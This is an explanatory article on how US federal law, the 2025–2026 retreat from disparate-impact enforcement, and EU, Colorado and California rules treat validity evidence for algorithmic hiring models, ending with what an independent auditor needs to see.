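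Local Law 144 requires no evidence that a tool's scores relate to the job, and it sets no minimum ratio. Even under perfect enforcement, an employer could comply with a valid model, a random one, or one with a ratio of 0.40, as long as it published the figures. Auditors can do more if they choose. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats the comparison of groups as the legal minimum and adds sections on governance and risk assessment. A vendor that trained its model on retention or performance already has the data to calculate a validity coefficient, and could report it in one more column of the published table.

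## Who requires evidence of validity, and who checks it?

A private employer in the United States doesn't have to prove that a hiring model is valid before using it. Under federal law, it needs validity evidence mainly as a defence, after somebody has shown that the model disadvantages a protected group. The employer collects that evidence itself or pays someone else to, and outsiders rarely see it without a lawsuit or an investigation. Since 2025, the federal government has been abandoning the part of the law that makes this defence necessary.

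### How the courts came to ask for validation

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black employees challenged a power company's requirement of a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither criterion was significantly related to doing the job well, and both kept out Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII covers the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives, and that an employer could keep a practice that disproportionately excluded Black workers only if it was related to job performance.

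The Court addressed what counts as proof of validity in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where it rejected a study that an industrial psychologist had done for a North Carolina paper mill shortly before trial. The psychologist compared current employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court found that the supervisors had worked from a vague standard, so nobody could tell what criteria they had used. The scores also correlated with the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The employees in the study were experienced white workers, while the applicants who took the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. An auditor could raise the same objections to a hiring model that a vendor validated on a client's existing staff.

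In 1978 the Uniform Guidelines turned earlier case law into detailed standards, which treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made it easier for employers to defend such procedures by leaving the burden of persuasion with plaintiffs. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the current rules on the burden of proof into the statute.

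Suppose women sue over a model on the billing line that passed 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The case would go like this:

1. The women must show that the model caused the gap.
2. The phone company must then show that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might present a correlation of 0.20 between the model's scores and the share of calls that 194 past hires settled the first time.
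3. The women can still win by showing that the company refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with a smaller gap, such as a structured interview in place of a vocabulary test.

The 1991 Act also normally requires people suing to identify the particular practice that caused the gap, but if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, they may challenge the whole process. That could help applicants whom a model has rejected on a single score built from hundreds of features. The Act bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the phone company discovers that its model marks women down by 5 points, it has to repair or replace the model, because it can't add 5 points to every woman's score.

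### Guidelines that psychologists called inaccurate

Psychologists criticised the Uniform Guidelines long before the government did. McDaniel, Kepes and Banks argued in 2011 that the Guidelines had substantial influence on personnel selection but were inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice. The agencies adopted them a year after Schmidt and Hunter first attributed the variation in validity coefficients to sampling error, so the text reflects the older view that evidence from one workplace has little bearing on another. It also separates three kinds of validity study that the profession later merged into one concept.

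Tonowski (2011), in *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection*, replied that revising the Guidelines wouldn't necessarily meet these concerns and would introduce new complications. He thought the psychological profession was responsible for both the problem and its solution. The Guidelines partly support his view, because they commit the agencies to evaluate new strategies for showing validity as psychologists come to accept them. Psychologists also still disagree about basic figures. If an agency had based new rules on the 1998 validity estimate of 0.51 for cognitive ability tests, it would have had to justify those rules again after the estimate fell to 0.31 in 2022.

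But an employer in court has to defend its study against a 48-year-old text even though the profession hasn't reached agreement, and the judge may know little about which parts psychologists still accept.

### The government turns against its own rule

In an executive order of April 23, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on disparate impact. The EEOC did so, according to National Law Review, and on June 4, 2026 it adopted a national enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

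Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. The office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears being sued over unequal results will be tempted to choose people by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The office reasons that the government may not push private employers into discrimination that it couldn't practise itself. To keep Title VII from being struck down, it therefore interprets disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely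 *intentional* discrimination.

That reading changes each of the three steps in a lawsuit:

- The people suing must prove from the outset that the specific practice caused the gap, and outside factors did not.
- The employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be job-related.
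- Any alternative must work just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

By this standard, the Guidelines ask for far too much. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 documentation items marked "essential" for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence. It quoted a law professor who called these requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer, and noted that a popular guide to them runs to 192 pages. It also argued that the cost of validation pushes employers towards race-based decisions, because making their numbers match across racial groups is cheaper than doing a study.

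The complaint about cost is fair for small employers, many of which hire too few people for a criterion-related study. But the documentation items the opinion quotes to show "overbearing granularity" are useful. They include a full description of the criterion and how the employer measured it, the averages and standard deviations of the scores, and any adjustment for unreliable ratings or restricted range. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether a reported validity of 0.40 was 0.20 before adjustment.

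Some of the legal reasoning is also open to challenge. The opinion presumes that high-school graduation requirements are job-related, but such a requirement was among those Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The opinion distinguishes that case by stressing the risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a fair account of Duke Power, but the Court ruled on the assumption that there was no such intent.

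In the 1991 Act, Congress specified that the step on alternatives should follow the law as it stood on June 4, 1989. The opinion's rule that an alternative must match the employer's practice on cost relies on *Wards Cove*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 5. A 1988 opinion with similar language also supports the rule, but only four justices joined that part. The rule could decide the billing-line case. A structured interview costs more to run than an automated vocabulary test, so the women's proposed alternative would probably fail on cost alone, even if it predicted performance equally well and narrowed the gap.

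The opinion cites *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), a dispute over written exams for promoting police officers, as evidence of burdensome litigation. The employers won that case. The federal appeals court accepted the exam as job-related, which suggests that judges have not applied the Guidelines as strictly as the opinion implies.

The opinion's examples don't include algorithms, but its standard would be easy for a fitted model to meet. If a company's model favoured former team captains, and so passed fewer women, the Guidelines would require the company to show that the scores predict performance, whereas the opinion might require only that teamwork could plausibly help on the billing line. People can think of a plausible reason for nearly any feature, so this standard would rarely catch a proxy.

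### The replies

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses hire on performance, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Industrial psychologists had already argued nearly the opposite in SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), a brief for policymakers. The brief opposes rescinding the Guidelines because, it says, hiring by merit requires employers to study the job and test whether their procedures predict performance. Without such a framework, it argues, each manager decides what merit means. SIOP wants the agencies to keep the Guidelines or, failing that, replace them at once with a modernised version, and it warns that employers would otherwise face a patchwork of court rulings and state rules.

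The weakest claim in SIOP's brief is that research spanning 85 years shows productivity gains of 20 to 50 percent from well-designed selection. The brief cites the article in which Sackett and colleagues lowered most of the old validity estimates. The gain from selection is proportional to validity, so lower validities mean smaller gains. The argument for checking whether a test works still holds if the gains are smaller.

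On July 1 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, summarised in the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, so it was never only about motive. They object to the Justice Department's reliance on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights case about drawing electoral districts. They also say the department offered no evidence that employers respond to disparate-impact law by choosing people by race.

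The constitutional argument depends on that last point, and neither side has much data on it. *Ricci* shows that it has happened. It also shows how validity evidence can reduce the pressure, because an employer that can prove its exam is job-related has less reason to discard the results.

The former officials also worry about AI. They describe disparate-impact law as one of the few laws that make employers examine automated decision systems, and they think the opinion appears designed to let employers use screening tools they haven't validated.

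### Where federal law stands in late 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't bind the courts, change Title VII or overrule *Griggs*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that lawyers and labour economists warned employers against treating the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their tests, because it can't protect them from private lawsuits or state enforcement.

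In July, OPM issued an interim rule that removed its references to the Guidelines from the federal hiring regulations, effective immediately, and invited comments for 60 days. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two changes the EEOC is working on. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the Guidelines' standards, to take effect in January 2027. It also planned to propose ending the duty to keep validation records and records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity, a change that requires public comment first. Law360 reported in the autumn that the rule rescinding the standards had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. According to the EEOC's summary of the plan, rescission wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

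If the rescission goes through, an employer that has caused an adverse impact will still have to prove job-relatedness in court, but without an official method. National Law Review describes the Guidelines as a safe harbour that employers would lose. Courts may still apply the Guidelines' principles, because these draw on Supreme Court decisions and professional practice. The SIOP Principles are the obvious substitute. SIOP says the committee that revised them asked for a thorough legal review, but following them doesn't guarantee that a judge will accept the result.

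Ending the record-keeping duty could do more damage than ending the standards, because a company can still run a validation study under a different standard, but not if it has deleted the scores of the people it rejected. Lawyers are advising employers to keep these records because they may be the company's best defence and destroying them can cause trouble in a lawsuit. Lawyers also advise doing the analysis under attorney-client privilege, which would let a company learn that its model doesn't work and keep that to itself.

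Without the EEOC, enforcement depends mainly on state agencies and rejected applicants. Applicants usually don't know whether a model scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case so far, a rejected applicant sued a company whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent proceed, and in 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not cover age claims. However, employers can defend against these claims more easily, because they have to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, a lower standard than business necessity.

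### Rules outside Washington

Some other governments are adding duties while the federal government removes them. The table sets out what three of them ask of hiring tools.

| Law | Main duties | Start date | Who checks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, data checks, technical documentation, stated accuracy, human oversight | Originally August 2026; legislators agreed to postpone to December 2, 2027 | The provider itself |
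| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Notice, explanation of adverse decisions, human review | January 2027 | The employer itself |
| California civil rights rules | No automated system or selection criterion that discriminates; four years of records | October 1, 2025 | The employer itself |
| California privacy rules | Notice, access to information about the decision, and a right to opt out with exceptions | January 1, 2027 | The employer itself |

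The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It comes closest to requiring validity evidence, although it doesn't use the term. Providers must write down their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent, which is an early step towards construct evidence. They must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they could probably meet that requirement by reporting how often the model agrees with recruiters' past decisions.

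Under the EU AI Act, providers of most hiring systems assess their own compliance. National authorities can inspect the systems afterwards, with access to the documentation, the training data and, in some circumstances, the source code. No US regulator has a comparable general power over hiring software, and a plaintiff's expert gets such access only through discovery in a lawsuit.

Colorado has moved in the other direction. Its 2024 act would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. Legislators delayed the act, then replaced it before it took effect with the narrower law in the table, passed in May 2026. A candidate who receives an explanation under the new law may learn that a model counted her typing speed against her, but she won't learn whether typing speed predicts job performance.

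California's civil rights rules don't require employers to test for bias, but if an applicant sues, the quality, recency and results of the employer's testing, or the lack of any, count as evidence. A condition in the state's privacy rules could matter more. An employer may refuse a candidate's request to opt out of automated hiring decisions if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Proving that a tool works seems to call for criterion-related evidence, or at least content evidence. The privacy rules set no method and no minimum correlation, so employers will probably start by relying on whatever the vendor gives them.

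None of these laws requires a validity coefficient. Like New York City's Local Law 144, they focus on differences between groups and on telling people what happened to them.

### What an outsider would need to see

Where the law leaves room for an audit, plenty of people are qualified to do the validation work. Nancy Tippins told an EEOC hearing on AI that SIOP had more than 10,000 members, many rigorously trained in developing and validating selection procedures (*Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*). Fewer of them can analyze the internals of a language model, and few machine-learning engineers have done a job analysis, so a competent audit team probably needs both kinds of expert.

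Landers and Behrend proposed a common method for such teams in *Auditing the AI Auditors* (2023). Their psychological audit has twelve components in three groups. The first group covers the model, from its source data and design to its features and outputs. The second covers how people understand the model, including the employers who use it and the candidates it affects. An audit of the interview software would therefore examine what a recruiter takes a conscientiousness score of 64 to mean. The third group applies throughout the audit and includes cultural context, respect for the people involved and the soundness of the research behind every claim the developer makes.

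That last item makes the method rigorous, because it holds the auditor responsible for the quality of the evidence and not just its existence. But the method is broad, and its list of components sets no threshold for failure on any of them, so a client who pays for an audit can publish twelve thorough chapters without concluding whether the model passed.

An audit also depends on what the developer wrote down. SIOP's 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments ask developers to document all the steps and decisions in building and scoring an assessment, so that others can verify and audit them. For the billing line, that would mean keeping at least:

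- the job analysis, and the reason for choosing each criterion
- the source of the training labels, and who produced them under what instructions
- every feature or rubric item that the developer considered and dropped, with the reason
- the model version, prompt and cutoff in use on each date
- the scores of all applicants, including those the company rejected
- the size of each validation sample, the uncorrected correlation, and each correction

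Records of which model version produced each score are easy to overlook, and they cannot be reconstructed later. Without them, an auditor would pool scores from several versions of the model and treat them as one test.

Good records help an auditor only if the auditor can see them. A review by Zhao and Wei, published in September 2026, maps each kind of evidence about recruitment AI to the strongest claim it can support. The table below similarly maps each level of access that the phone company and its vendor might give an auditor to the strongest claim the auditor could then support.

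| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Strongest claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published summary of impact ratios | Check the arithmetic | In these data, the groups passed at these rates |
| Permission to submit invented applications | Vary one attribute at a time and repeat requests | This version, with this prompt, gives these attributes these weights |
| Job analysis and the full rubric | Put the rubric before a panel of experienced agents | The written criteria match the work |
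| Training data, labels and weights | Examine the label and refit the model | The model predicts its label for similar people |
| Every applicant's score, group and result | Calculate ratios at the real cutoff, stage by stage | The model widened or narrowed the gap at this stage |
| Scores matched to later job performance | Calculate validity for everyone and for each group | The scores predict this outcome among people like those hired |

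Submitting invented applications is the cheapest useful form of access, and the only one that works without the vendor's help, provided the auditor can use the employer's account. Researchers used this method to recover the weights in the Malt study. But terms of service can forbid it, and the vendor's public demonstration may use a different prompt from the employer's.

The evidence in the last row is the most valuable, but it is also the hardest to assemble because no single organisation has all of it. The vendor has the model and often the scores, while the employer knows who was hired and how they performed. An independent auditor could combine these records, and could also pool them across employers. If five call centres each hire 40 agents a year and use the same frozen model for similar work, together they would hire the 194 people needed to detect a correlation of 0.20 in one year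 instead of five. Each company would have to let a third party see its performance ratings and measure performance in roughly the same way as the others. A regulator could make both easier by setting a common format for the records. The only federal proposal about validation records so far is the EEOC's plan to stop requiring them.

Vendors have reason to be cautious about disclosure, because candidates could learn to game published features and because performance ratings are confidential. An auditor can address both concerns by working on the vendor's or employer's systems under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only the results.

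Protecting the auditor's independence is harder. The organisation being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides which data to hand over. New York City's law requires independent auditors, but New York State's reviewers found possible violations of that rule. An auditor who has to ask permission for each row of the table should at least list the requests the company refused, so that readers of the report know whether the phone company had no outcome data or withheld it.
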